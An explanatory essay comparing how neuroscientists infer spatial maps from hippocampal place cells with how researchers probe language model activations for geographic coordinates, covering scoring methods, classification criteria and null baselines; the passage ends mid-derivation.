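# Place cells and language model maps: whether the pitfalls of reading hippocampal firing as spatial also apply to probes

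## Place cells, probes and what it means to find a map

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain. Each fires mostly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Many neuroscientists take them as evidence that the brain contains a map of space. But the same firing can also come from the order of events, elapsed time or the task at hand, and experimenters have spent decades trying to distinguish these possibilities.

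There is a similar dispute about large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots. Researchers can estimate where a city is from the numbers a model computes for its name. Some conclude that the model has learned a map, while others suspect that the numbers reflect little more than which words tend to appear together. The history of place cells is relevant because neuroscientists have already found several ways a neural code can look more spatial than it is.

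### The hippocampus and the cognitive map

The human hippocampus is best known for its role in memory. *Hippocampal relational memory and spatial reconstruction* (Brown, Valoumas and Dulas, 2026) cites the most famous case, the patient HM, who could form almost no new memories of events after surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Work on rats focused instead on space, and drew on an idea older than the discovery of place cells.

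In 1946 the American psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered 18 new ones that fanned out from a central platform. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led closest to where the food had been. Tolman concluded that rats learn not only a chain of responses to stimuli but also a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, from which they can infer a shortcut. But in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) collected 13 published studies, including the original, and found that animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of 47 experiments. More often, the animals favoured paths next to the one they already knew. Duvelle and Grieves leave open whether animals have cognitive maps, but argue that this maze, on its own, is poor evidence for them.

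By the time most of those doubts had accumulated, researchers had found a possible physical basis for Tolman's idea. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) lowered fine electrodes into the hippocampus of 23 rats and recorded 76 "units", each the electrical signal of what they took to be a single neuron. The rats moved about on a 24 by 36 centimetre platform with a curtain around three sides. Eight units responded only, or most strongly, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way.

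Those eight units were less clear-cut than textbook place cells. The best example fired only when the rat faced certain directions while an experimenter held it by the back and shoulder, and the unit stopped responding when the lights were turned off. Among the remaining 68 units, 21 followed the animal's movements, 14 seemed to follow arousal or attention, and 31 had no pattern the experimenters could interpret. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed from this small sample that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial reference map.

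O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel developed the proposal into a full theory in a 1978 book. In a summary published a year later, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) described a map as a set of place representations joined by rules that stand for the distances and directions between them. The animal derives those distances and directions from its own movements as it explores. No single landmark is essential, since many different sets of cues can identify the same place. O'Keefe and Nadel contrasted maps with route strategies, such as heading for a light or turning right at a certain corner. Unlike route strategies, a map lets the animal set out for a place it cannot perceive from where it is, by whatever way is open.

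The theory gained much support. In 2005 May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues reported grid cells, neurons in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. The Mosers shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with O'Keefe, and the Nobel Assembly (2014) described the combined system as an "inner GPS".

Cognitive map theory has always had rivals, though. Brown and colleagues describe relational memory theory as the view that the hippocampus binds together arbitrary elements of an experience, with space as one kind of relation among several. Other theorists treat sequences as basic. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, defend the cognitive map against both. They accept that hippocampal neurons respond to smells, sounds and objects, but argue that when a stimulus is presented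 in more than one location, the response almost always depends on where the animal is.

### Three explanations for one cell

A place cell's place field is the region in which it fires. To find the field, an experimenter tracks the animal, notes its position at each spike (each electrical pulse from the neuron) and plots the spikes on a plan of the enclosure. A cluster shows where the cell fires but does not show what makes it fire there.

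Suppose a rat runs along a straight track to reach food, always from the same end and always at half a metre per second. One of its hippocampal cells fires each time the rat is two metres along. A plot of the cell's spikes against position shows a neat place field at the two-metre mark. But the rat always reaches that mark four seconds after setting off, so a plot of the same spikes against time would show an equally neat peak at four seconds.

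At least three explanations fit this record. The cell may respond to location, in which case it would fire at the two-metre mark however the rat got there. Its firing may instead be sequence-driven, depending on the steps taken, the time elapsed or the distance run before that point, and not on the current location. Or the firing may be context-dependent, so that the cell fires at the two-metre mark only when the rat is on its way to food, for example, and would fire differently there on the way back. The rat in the example is only ever on its way to food, so the record contains no other condition for comparison.

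Position and time rise together on every run of this kind, so the experimenter has to change the procedure rather than collect more runs. If the rat ran twice as fast, a cell that responds to location would still fire at two metres, now two seconds into the run, but a cell that follows elapsed time would not fire until four metres. Moving the starting point one metre forward would separate location from distance run, because the location cell would still fire at the two-metre mark while the distance cell would fire at the three-metre mark.

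Abramson, Kraus and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells*, note that researchers first reported "time cells", which fire at a set interval after a triggering event, in rats on a running wheel whose speed nobody controlled. This left it unclear whether the cells followed time or distance, because an animal running at a steady speed could work out either from the other. Location might also affect the firing, so O'Keefe and Krupic would like to see recordings from the same cells with the wheel in different parts of the room before accepting that the cells follow only time.

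The explanations also do not exclude one another. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) reviews "splitter cells", which fire on the stem of a T-shaped maze at rates that depend on whether the rat is about to turn left or right. It also discusses remapping, a change in where, or whether, place cells fire when the context changes. In both cases location still affects firing, but a plot of spikes against position alone would miss part of what drives the cell. The 1971 cell that fired only when a hand was on the rat's back is an early example.

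### From text to activations, and from activations to coordinates

The language models discussed here are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a fixed list of numbers, the same in every sentence. Every layer then revises the list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. By the middle layers, the activation for "Paris" can differ between a sentence about Texas and a sentence about the Louvre. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the whole network to raise the probability of the actual next token. Latitude and longitude are never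 training targets, although some of the text will mention them.

To look for geography inside such a model, researchers use a probe, a simple second model that they train to predict some property from activations. A linear probe estimates latitude, for instance, by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results. It uses another set of weights for longitude. Researchers fit the weights to bring the estimates as close as possible to the true coordinates of a training set of places, then test the probe on places they left out. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Because a weighted sum can do so little by itself, accurate estimates for the left-out places suggest that the information was already in the activations in an accessible form.

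Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method to Llama-2, Meta's family of language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and saved the activation at the last token of each name at every layer. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the places' coordinates, and could draw a recognisable map of the world from the predictions. Each activation in the largest model has 8,192 numbers, so the probe has that many weights for each coordinate, and they acknowledge that this leaves room for a good deal of memorisation.

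In both a place-field plot and a probe, the researcher supplies the coordinates. The rat's position comes from tracking equipment and the latitude of Paris comes from a database. The researcher then tests how well those values match the brain's or the model's activity. A good match is informative, but it cannot by itself establish that the brain or the model organises anything by those coordinates.

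### Map or word associations?

When a probe puts Paris in roughly the right spot, is it reading a map, or traces of which words appear together?

The second possibility is easiest to see with static word embeddings, which are older and simpler than transformers. Each word has one fixed vector (a list of numbers), learned from which words occur near it. "Paris" has the same vector whether the text concerns France or Texas. Words that occur near similar words get similar vectors, so "Paris" ends up close to "Lyon" and "French". A probe could learn to place words with French associations at about 47 degrees north and 2 degrees east. It would then place Paris about 210 kilometres from its true position, close enough to look correct on a world map.

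Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe an extreme version of this, in which a model has an independent feature for each country that is on when a place belongs to that country and off otherwise. A probe could give the French feature a weight equal to the latitude of the middle of France, do the same for every other country, and so place every city at the centre of its country. The model would represent only country membership, and the geography would come from the coordinates on which the researchers trained the probe.

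The parallel with the rat on the track is fairly close. The rat always runs in the same way, so its location coincides with elapsed time. Similarly, people tend to write about neighbouring places together, so geographic proximity coincides with proximity in text. The experiments in *World Properties without World Models* (2026) suggest that this overlap is large, since static embeddings reproduce much of the evidence for maps in language models.

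According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and this is enough to give the learned vectors the shape of a curved sheet. If so, word associations could produce a map as well as be mistaken for one, a complication with no obvious counterpart in the rat example. The question "Does the model have a map?" is then too coarse, and it helps to split it into claims that need different evidence.

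### Decodable, map-like, used

The weakest claim is that an observer can use a probe to decode coordinates. On the constant-speed track, an observer could decode the rat's position perfectly from cells whose firing depends only on elapsed time. Gurnee and Tegmark state explicitly that accurate decoding does not imply that the model uses the information.

A stronger claim is that the code is map-like, meaning that its structure mirrors spatial relations. Places near each other should have similar codes, and distances and directions between codes should correspond regularly to those on the ground. The code with one feature per country fails this test even though a probe can decode coordinates from it. If the features are independent and equally strong, the code for France is as far from the code for Belgium as it is from the code for New Zealand. Researchers agree less on how much regularity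 to require. O'Keefe and Nadel required distances and directions, whereas some researchers think place cells form something closer to a "cognitive graph". *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (2025) describes such a graph as a set of separate locations joined by links, where distance is the number of links. An underground railway diagram is map-like only in this looser sense.

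The strongest claim is that the animal or the model uses the structure to produce its behaviour. Testing this requires intervening on the neural activity or the activations and checking whether behaviour or output changes as the map would predict. Gurnee and Tegmark ran some tests of this kind on individual neurons, but they only conjecture that a fuller causal world model rests on these representations.

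O'Keefe and Dostrovsky went from the weakest claim to the strongest within five pages. They inferred a map from eight units whose firing correlated with position and direction, then suggested that losing this map accounts for most or all of the behavioural problems of rats with hippocampal damage, including poor performance in mazes. The damage does show that the hippocampus matters for such tasks, but a lesion removes everything the hippocampus does, and Brown and colleagues point to patients whose hippocampal lesions impaired their memory for non-spatial relations. Losing either a map or a more general memory system would be expected to cause trouble in a maze.

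## How place fields and map probes are measured

Studies of place cells and of language model maps both start from a correlation with position and turn it into a score. They calculate the score differently, and each calculation depends on choices that the finished plot or map does not show.

### From spikes to a score

To find a cell's place field, researchers build a rate map, which shows how fast the cell fires in each part of an enclosure. *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* (Yagishita, Yokoi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. Rats foraged for chocolate milk for ten minutes in each of five rooms while a ceiling camera recorded their position 25 times a second. The researchers split each floor into bins of 7 by 7 centimetres. For each bin, they divided the number of spikes a cell fired there by the time the rat spent there.

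The division matters because rats do not spread their time evenly. Suppose a cell fires twice a second wherever the rat is. If the rat sits in a corner bin for a minute, the cell fires 120 spikes there, but only ten in a bin where the rat spends five seconds. A plot of raw spikes would wrongly suggest a place field in the corner, while the rate map would show two spikes per second in both bins. Short visits still give unreliable rates, so Yagishita and colleagues then smoothed the map by replacing each bin's rate with a weighted average of that bin and its neighbours, giving nearer bins more weight.

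The next step condenses the map into one number, the cell's spatial information:

I = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ/R) log₂(rᵢ/R)

Here pᵢ is the share of time the animal spends in bin i, rᵢ is the cell's firing rate in that bin, and R is the cell's average rate over the whole session. The sum runs over all bins, and a bin where the cell never fires adds nothing. The result, in bits per spike, measures roughly how much a single spike narrows down the animal's location.

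In an example enclosure, an animal spends equal time in each of four bins. If a cell fires at 8 spikes per second (8 Hz) in the first bin and is silent in the others, its average rate is 2 Hz and the ratio for the first bin is 4. The formula gives ¼ × 4 × log₂4, or 2 bits. This is the maximum, since 2 bits are enough to identify one bin out of four. A second cell fires at 3, 2, 2 and 1 Hz, and its average is also 2 Hz. The two middle bins add nothing, because log₂1 is zero, and the other two bring the total to about 0.09 bits. This cell fires more at one end of the enclosure than at the other, but a single spike from it gives very little information about where the animal is.

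The score also depends on bin size. If an experimenter merges the four bins into two, the first cell fires at 4 Hz in one and 0 Hz in the other, and its score drops from 2 bits to 1 although its spikes have not changed. Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues found in *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* (2026) that, in real recordings, finer bins raise spatial information and smoothing lowers it.

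A high score can even come from almost no data. A cell that fires only one spike in the whole session also scores 2 bits, because all its firing is in one bin. Researchers therefore compare the real score with scores from shuffled data. Yagishita and colleagues shifted all of a cell's spike times along the recording by a random amount, which breaks the link between the spikes and the rat's position, and recalculated the score. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted the cell as a place cell only if its real score was higher than 99% of the shuffled scores. The cell with one spike would fail, because its spike lands in a single bin after every shift and the shuffled scores are just as high. Yagishita and colleagues also required an average firing rate above 0.05 Hz and a peak rate above 0.5 Hz.

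None of this separates place from time when every run is the same. If the rat that always runs at half a metre per second is on a 3.2-metre track with four 80-centimetre bins, it spends 1.6 seconds in each bin and reaches the middle of the third four seconds after setting off. A cell that fires only around the four-second point, wherever the rat is, would fire all its spikes in the third bin and score 2 bits, and so would a cell that responds to the two-metre mark. Because the two cells fire the same spikes, any test that uses only spikes and positions, including the shuffle, must give them the same result.

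### Which cells count as place cells

Spatial information is only one of several criteria in use. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, applied four of them to the same recordings. Four mice ran along a two-metre corridor in virtual reality while a microscope recorded calcium levels in their hippocampal cells, which rise when a cell fires. The share of cells that counted as place cells ranged from 47.0% to 3.9%:

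| Criterion | What a cell must do | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Information | carry more spatial information than 95% of its shuffled versions | 47.0% |
| Peak | have a higher peak of activity than 99% of its shuffled versions | 34.5% |
| Stability | show a similar pattern in both halves of the session, judged against other cells | 16.5% |
| Combination | have a field of suitable size and strength, and be active there on at least 20% of runs | 3.9% |

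Only 1.1% of cells met all four criteria. The spread is more worrying because the strict criteria did not simply pick out the best of the cells that passed the lenient ones. The information and peak criteria agreed on 28.7% of cells, and they were the only pair whose overlap was clearly greater than chance. Many cells that failed the stability test had a field that moved, appeared or disappeared partway through the session. Grijseels and colleagues leave open whether such cells should count as place cells. They recommend the peak criterion, largely because it did well on simulated cells whose fields they had set themselves. The real data had no independent record of which cells were place cells.

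The choice of criterion also affects comparisons between species. Zhang and colleagues list 22 rodent studies. Most used spatial information, and those that set a cut-off for it chose a value between 0.25 and 0.5 bits per spike. Studies of human patients have mostly used analysis of variance (ANOVA) instead, which compares how much a cell's firing differs between locations with how much it differs between repeated visits to the same location.

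Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on recordings from four rats on a real track and from 19 epilepsy patients whom a computer moved along a virtual one. The recordings covered the hippocampus and some neighbouring regions. The table shows the percentage of neurons that each method picked out, first with the threshold for spatial information set by shuffled data and then with it fixed at 0.25 bits. ANOVA used shuffled data in both cases.

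| Species and standard for spatial information | Both methods | ANOVA only | Spatial information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, shuffled data | 69.4 | 14.1 | 4.6 |
| Rats, fixed cut-off | 57.5 | 26.0 | 9.4 |
| Humans, shuffled data | 12.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Humans, fixed cut-off | 1.0 | 13.1 | 9.1 |

With the fixed cut-off, the two methods select almost entirely different human neurons, partly because human neurons often have high background rates, which lower the spatial information score. If the cell that fires at 8, 0, 0 and 0 Hz gains a steady 2 Hz everywhere, its rates become 10, 2, 2 and 2 Hz and its score falls from 2 bits to about 0.45, although its field is as strong and as reliable as before. Spatial information also barely changes when a cell fires inconsistently. If a cell with no background firing stays silent on half of its runs, its rate in the field and its average rate both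 halve, so their ratio and the score stay the same. ANOVA would give that cell a much lower score.

Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing against shuffled data rather than using fixed cut-offs, and the table supports this recommendation. Even with shuffled data, far fewer human neurons than rat neurons qualify as place cells, but the patients also differed from the rats in ways that could weaken spatial firing, such as passive movement, a virtual track and medication.

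These disagreements concern how sharp, strong or stable a field must be. A better criterion would settle them but would not show what drives the cell. In the constant-speed example, a reliable timing cell could pass all of these tests. Grijseels and colleagues note that some hippocampal cells in such corridors track reward or distance travelled, and that it is unclear whether the same cells serve as place cells in other settings.

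### Fitting a probe

A rate map describes one neuron, whereas a probe combines thousands of numbers. This makes the probe more powerful but also more likely to give misleading results. Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probes with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum while keeping the weights small.

Let A be a table of activations with one row per place and one column for each number in the activation. Let Y hold the true latitude and longitude of each place in two columns. The probe is a table of weights W, and its predictions are AW. Ridge regression chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

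‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the number λ sets its strength. Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents of the training places that do not hold elsewhere. The best weights have an exact formula:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is now the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out each training place in turn and checking how well a probe fitted to the others predicted it. They then scored the finished probe on a separate test set.

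"Language Models Represent Space and Time" used 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. It included only places whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years, so the list leans towards places that English speakers read about. The study also used smaller sets for the United States (29,997 places) and New York City (19,838). It ran all three sets through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

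They took the activation at the last token of each name, so a state or country at the end could have revealed the location. About a quarter of the world places ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token was no longer the name of a state or country. But "Iowa" still comes earlier in the name, and the model's attention can carry information from it to the last token.

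### What the probes recovered

The measure of success is R², the share of the variance in the true coordinates that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average location every time. These are the scores on test places, from activations 60% of the way through each model's layers:

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
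| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

A probe with an R² of 0.91 can still make large errors, because R² is based on squared errors. If the longitudes in a test set have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be the square root of 0.09, or 0.3, times 70 degrees. That is 21 degrees, slightly more than the difference in longitude between Paris and Warsaw. A probe that scores above 0.9 can therefore place cities on the right continent but misplace many of them by the width of several countries.

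The New York scores are much lower, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to the obscurity of most of the places, such as the Borden Avenue Bridge, which few documents mention. They point out that the largest model improves most on this set and suggest that bigger models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. In all three sets, scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. *World Properties without World Models* reproduced the Llama-2 results on the same world places in 2026, so the basic finding is solid, though its explanation is disputed.

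Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a weighted sum was enough by training a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 units between input and output. It scored at most 0.02 higher than the linear probe on the world and US sets, and slightly lower on New York at every model size. The nonlinear probe therefore extracted little or no location information that the linear probe missed.

In another test, aimed at memorisation, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced each activation to its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and trained probes on only the first few. This cuts the number of weights by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and finding the components requires no coordinates. The probes needed few components to put places in roughly the right order from north to south and from east to west, but many more to reach a high R². They infer that location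 is among the main things that distinguish the activations, and that the probe needs its extra weights mostly to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. The result makes pure memorisation less likely, but it is weaker evidence against word associations, because a difference between French and Japanese vocabulary could also be among the largest sources of variation.

They also tested whether a probe trained on some kinds of place works for others, since a model might encode the latitude of lakes separately from that of cities. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 when the probe was trained without the kind of place being tested, so different kinds of place share much of the code. A harder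 test leaves out a whole country instead of a kind of place.

Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the prompt. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude, or hinting that the place was in the United States or New York, made little or no difference. Writing the name in capitals lowered the probe's scores, and putting ten random tokens before it lowered them more, to a degree that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. The coordinates are therefore not a fixed property of the name, as a static word embedding would be. But random tokens before a name might disrupt anything the model recalls about it, so the drop is not specific evidence for or against a map.

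### Newer models and other ways of decoding

Later research extended the method to newer models and other kinds of spatial information. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) decoded relations between pairs of places instead of coordinates. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on the wards (small electoral districts) of British cities. Linear classifiers used the models' activations to detect relations such as whether one ward was north of another, close to it, or on its border. For most models, the classifiers also worked on new wording and on a region absent from their training data, but they did consistently worse for the Mistral models.

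Radouane and colleagues also asked the models such questions directly. The models reached moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but their answers to paired yes-or-no questions were often inconsistent. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one ward is east of another and when asked whether it is west of it. Evidently, a probe can decode spatial relations from a model that does not apply them reliably.

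The weak New York scores leave open how much detail newer models hold about a single city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B using descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Before any training on the task, two of the three models did worse at describing locations in these cities than a baseline that picked a listing's description at random. The researchers then trained the models to produce descriptions from locations, and used nonlinear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. The probes' errors were lower after this training for all three models.

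Chu and colleagues grouped the original models' activations into clusters and plotted them on a map of Los Angeles, where the clusters were scattered almost at random. This task differs from placing a famous name on a world map, but the result suggests that a newer model does not automatically represent fine local geography. The improvement after training is less surprising, since the researchers had supplied the location of every listing as an input in some form.

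Other researchers have decoded positions that a model could not have memorised from its original training text. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the positions of objects in artificial scenes. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained a model on local descriptions and then recovered the coordinates of places from its last layer with high accuracy, including for the 10% of places held out of the probe's training. However, the probe was nonlinear and could compute more of the answer itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how directly the activations express location.

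One way to limit the probe's contribution is to avoid fitted weights. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used embeddings from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Each embedding is a list of numbers summarising a whole text. The researchers chose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair and added up the differences to define an axis. They then ranked other items by how closely their embeddings pointed along this axis, and the rankings recovered meaningful geographic structure. Without fitted weights there is little room for memorisation, but the researchers still used what they already knew to choose the examples at each end of the scale.

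Place cell recordings are usually compared with shuffled spikes from the same cell. Language model probes can be compared with probes of an untrained network of the same design. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for the coordinates of Manhattan intersections in a trained model, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude in a randomly initialised one. Against that baseline, a score of 0.5 would not be evidence that the model had learned anything. Garg (2026) argues more generally in *How High Is 0.6?* that an R² can't be interpreted without knowing how much simple inputs already predict.

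### Position, or something that varies with it

The experimenter supplies the coordinates, so both calculations would work just as well with any other quantity. For example, the bins in the spatial information formula could be intervals of time, and the scores for the rat moving at constant speed would not change.

In the ridge formula, the part that multiplies Y depends only on the activations and the penalty, so researchers can replace the coordinates with any other list of numbers and get the best weights for that list. For example, the sun reaches its highest point an hour earlier for every 15 degrees farther east, so dividing longitude by 15 gives the difference in hours between local solar time and solar time at Greenwich. A probe for solar time would have weights one-fifteenth the size of those for longitude and exactly the same R². Researchers could therefore claim that Llama-2 represents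 solar time, using the same evidence that supports the east–west half of the map.

The activations are unlikely to encode solar time and more likely to encode country, language, climate or regional vocabulary. These follow position less exactly, but a probe can combine several of them into a good estimate of it. Testing the probe on left-out places does not rule them out, because a left-out French town shares its country, language and vocabulary with the French towns in the training set.

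## What simple baselines reproduce without a map

Researchers can test whether a score depends on a map or on something else that varies with position by running the same analysis on a system without a map. If that system scores as high as the brain or the language model, the score is not evidence for a map. If it scores lower, the difference still needs explaining. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have both built such baselines, and several score well.

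### Slow drift in unrelated signals

The simplest baseline is a signal unrelated to the task. It should fail every test, but it often passes if it changes slowly.

The striatum is a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn from rewards. Many neuroscientists believe that some of its neurons represent "action values", an animal's running estimates of how much reward each available action will bring. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) checked the standard method for finding such neurons by applying it to simulated neurons.

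Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an experiment in which a subject repeatedly chose between two actions. The chance of reward stayed fixed within a block of trials and changed between blocks, and a session of four blocks averaged 174 trials. The standard analysis classifies a neuron as an action-value neuron if its trial-by-trial spike count correlates significantly with the estimated value of exactly one of the two actions. When the simulated neurons did follow an action value, the analysis identified 42% of them. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then simulated neurons whose firing rate took a small random step up or down after every trial, with no link to the task. The analysis classified 42% of these as action-value neurons too, although chance should have produced slightly less than 10%.

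The error arises because the significance test treats every trial as independent. Action values change gradually as the subject learns, and a drifting firing rate also changes gradually, so neighbouring trials largely repeat the same comparison. In the extreme case, where both signals stay constant within each block, 174 trials amount to only four independent observations, and two unrelated signals can easily correlate by chance over so few. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the false identifications, and the share of randomly drifting neurons that are falsely identified should even grow with the number of trials.

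Real neurons drift enough for this to matter. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings from earlier experiments with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The standard analysis found "action-value neurons" in 36% of cells from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test, in which a neuron's firing must follow the action values of its own session more closely than those of other sessions. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, the standard analysis classified 32% of neurons as action-value neurons, while the stricter test classified only 3.6%. The stricter test does miss some genuine cases, since it detected 29% of simulated action-value neurons where the standard analysis detected 42%. But a proportional loss would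 have reduced the 32% only to about 22%, so missed cases alone do not explain the drop. They conclude that the evidence for action values in the striatum is inadequate, but do not claim that the striatum lacks them.

They also found a problem that correcting for drift does not solve. They simulated a learner that adjusts its choices directly, without computing action values, and gave it neurons that follow its probability of choosing one action. The standard analysis classified 38% of these as action-value neurons, because the probability of a choice rises and falls with the values a researcher would infer from the choices. The neurons do carry information about the task, but that information is about choice probability, much as a timing cell on the constant-speed track carries information about time.

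Drift is less of a problem in place cell studies. A foraging rat crosses its enclosure many times in a session, so its position usually changes much faster than a drifting firing rate. When researchers shuffle the data by shifting all of a cell's spikes in time by the same amount, the shuffled data keep most of the drift, so drift raises the real and shuffled scores alike. Drift is a bigger problem when a study compares conditions that change slowly, such as two rooms the rat visits one after the other.

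Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) corrected for drift in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a survey of 139 mice. Drift can occur when the recording probe slowly moves through the brain. In the task, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. The researchers chose the side at random, making one side more likely than the other for 20 to 100 trials at a time. They used the same rules to generate "pseudo-sessions", typically 200 lists of lefts and rights that no mouse had seen, and tried to decode each list from the real brain activity. Any consistent success had to come from something like drift, so they used these scores to correct the score for the real list.

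Meshulam and colleagues point out that this correction does not control for related variables. A region from which they could decode the side of the stimulus might instead encode the mouse's choice, which usually matched that side. When they held the other variables constant and examined neurons one at a time, only 0.5% varied with the side of the stimulus.

### Place cells in networks that recognise objects

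A more demanding baseline is a system that processes rich input but has no spatial task. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) used neural networks already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory and marked out a grid of 17 by 17 points in a square area within it. At each point they took 24 pictures, turning 15 degrees each time, and ran each picture through the networks separately. The networks received no information about movement and kept no memory of earlier pictures.

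Luo and colleagues then plotted the activity of each unit (artificial neuron) in the networks across the square and classified the units by criteria from the neuroscience literature. Among other criteria, a place cell needed a field that covered at least 10 pixels of the plot and at most half of the area. Many units qualified as place cells, as head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a particular way) or as border cells (which fire near walls), and most active units fitted more than one type. Linear decoders trained on 30% of the locations could also estimate position, heading and distance to the nearest wall at the remaining locations, with errors far below chance.

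Untrained networks with random weights gave similar results. Pictures from neighbouring points look alike, and most networks turn similar pictures into similar numbers, whatever their weights. A unit's activity therefore changes gradually across the floor and must peak somewhere, and on a plot that peak can look like a place field. The same effect may help explain why the coordinates of Manhattan intersections were partly decodable from an untrained transformer, with an R² of about 0.5.

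Luo and colleagues also removed the units that looked most like place cells and trained new decoders on the rest. The position error barely changed, even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights reduced accuracy more, but some decoding was still possible. They concluded that spatial cell types are superfluous and that the concept "should be relegated to history".

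The journal eLife, which published three reviews with the paper, judged the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. One reviewer noted that rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark, where these networks would have nothing to process, and suspected that distinctive features on the walls of the virtual square had made the locations unusually easy to tell apart. Another objected that the decoders were trained on true positions, so the researchers had in a sense turned an object recogniser into a navigation system.

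The most detailed review accepted the networks as a useful null hypothesis, but argued that this undermines the idea of place cells only if recorded cells do no better than the artificial units. On the paper's evidence, the recorded cells do better. Most of the artificial units depended on heading as well as location, whereas many hippocampal cells fire whichever way the animal faces. The example units were also more weakly tuned than real place cells, and the paper's criteria seemed looser than common measures such as spatial information. The reviewer added that decoding a position is not the same as navigating, so a fair test would remove the units from a network that was navigating.

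In a provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, so they did not expect it to explain every finding. They defended linear decoders as standard practice and noted that decoding also worked on untrained networks. But the decoders for those networks also learned from true positions, so this doesn't answer the objection about true positions. A better answer is that the place fields appeared in plots made without a decoder. Luo and colleagues planned to blur the pictures to match a rodent's eyesight, vary the room and test for remapping.

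The darkness objection counts strongly against the idea that place cells are by-products of vision, but it does not make the criteria a good test for a spatial system. If a random network can meet them, meeting them is weak evidence for such a system, and better evidence has to come from what else recorded cells do. The removal experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Luo and colleagues draw. Because they trained a new decoder after each removal, it shows that many units carry information about position, but not which units an animal's brain would rely on.

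### A list of countries instead of a map

For language models, the most important baseline is Gurnee and Tegmark's hypothetical code with one feature per country and no other information about location. Let f_c(x) be 1 if place x is in country c and 0 otherwise. A linear probe for latitude then has this form:

predicted latitude of x = Σ w_c f_c(x)

The sum runs over all countries, but only one term is not zero, so the prediction is simply the weight for the place's own country. The weight that minimises the squared error is the average latitude of the training places in that country. The resulting score is roughly:

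R² = 1 − (variance within countries) / (total variance)

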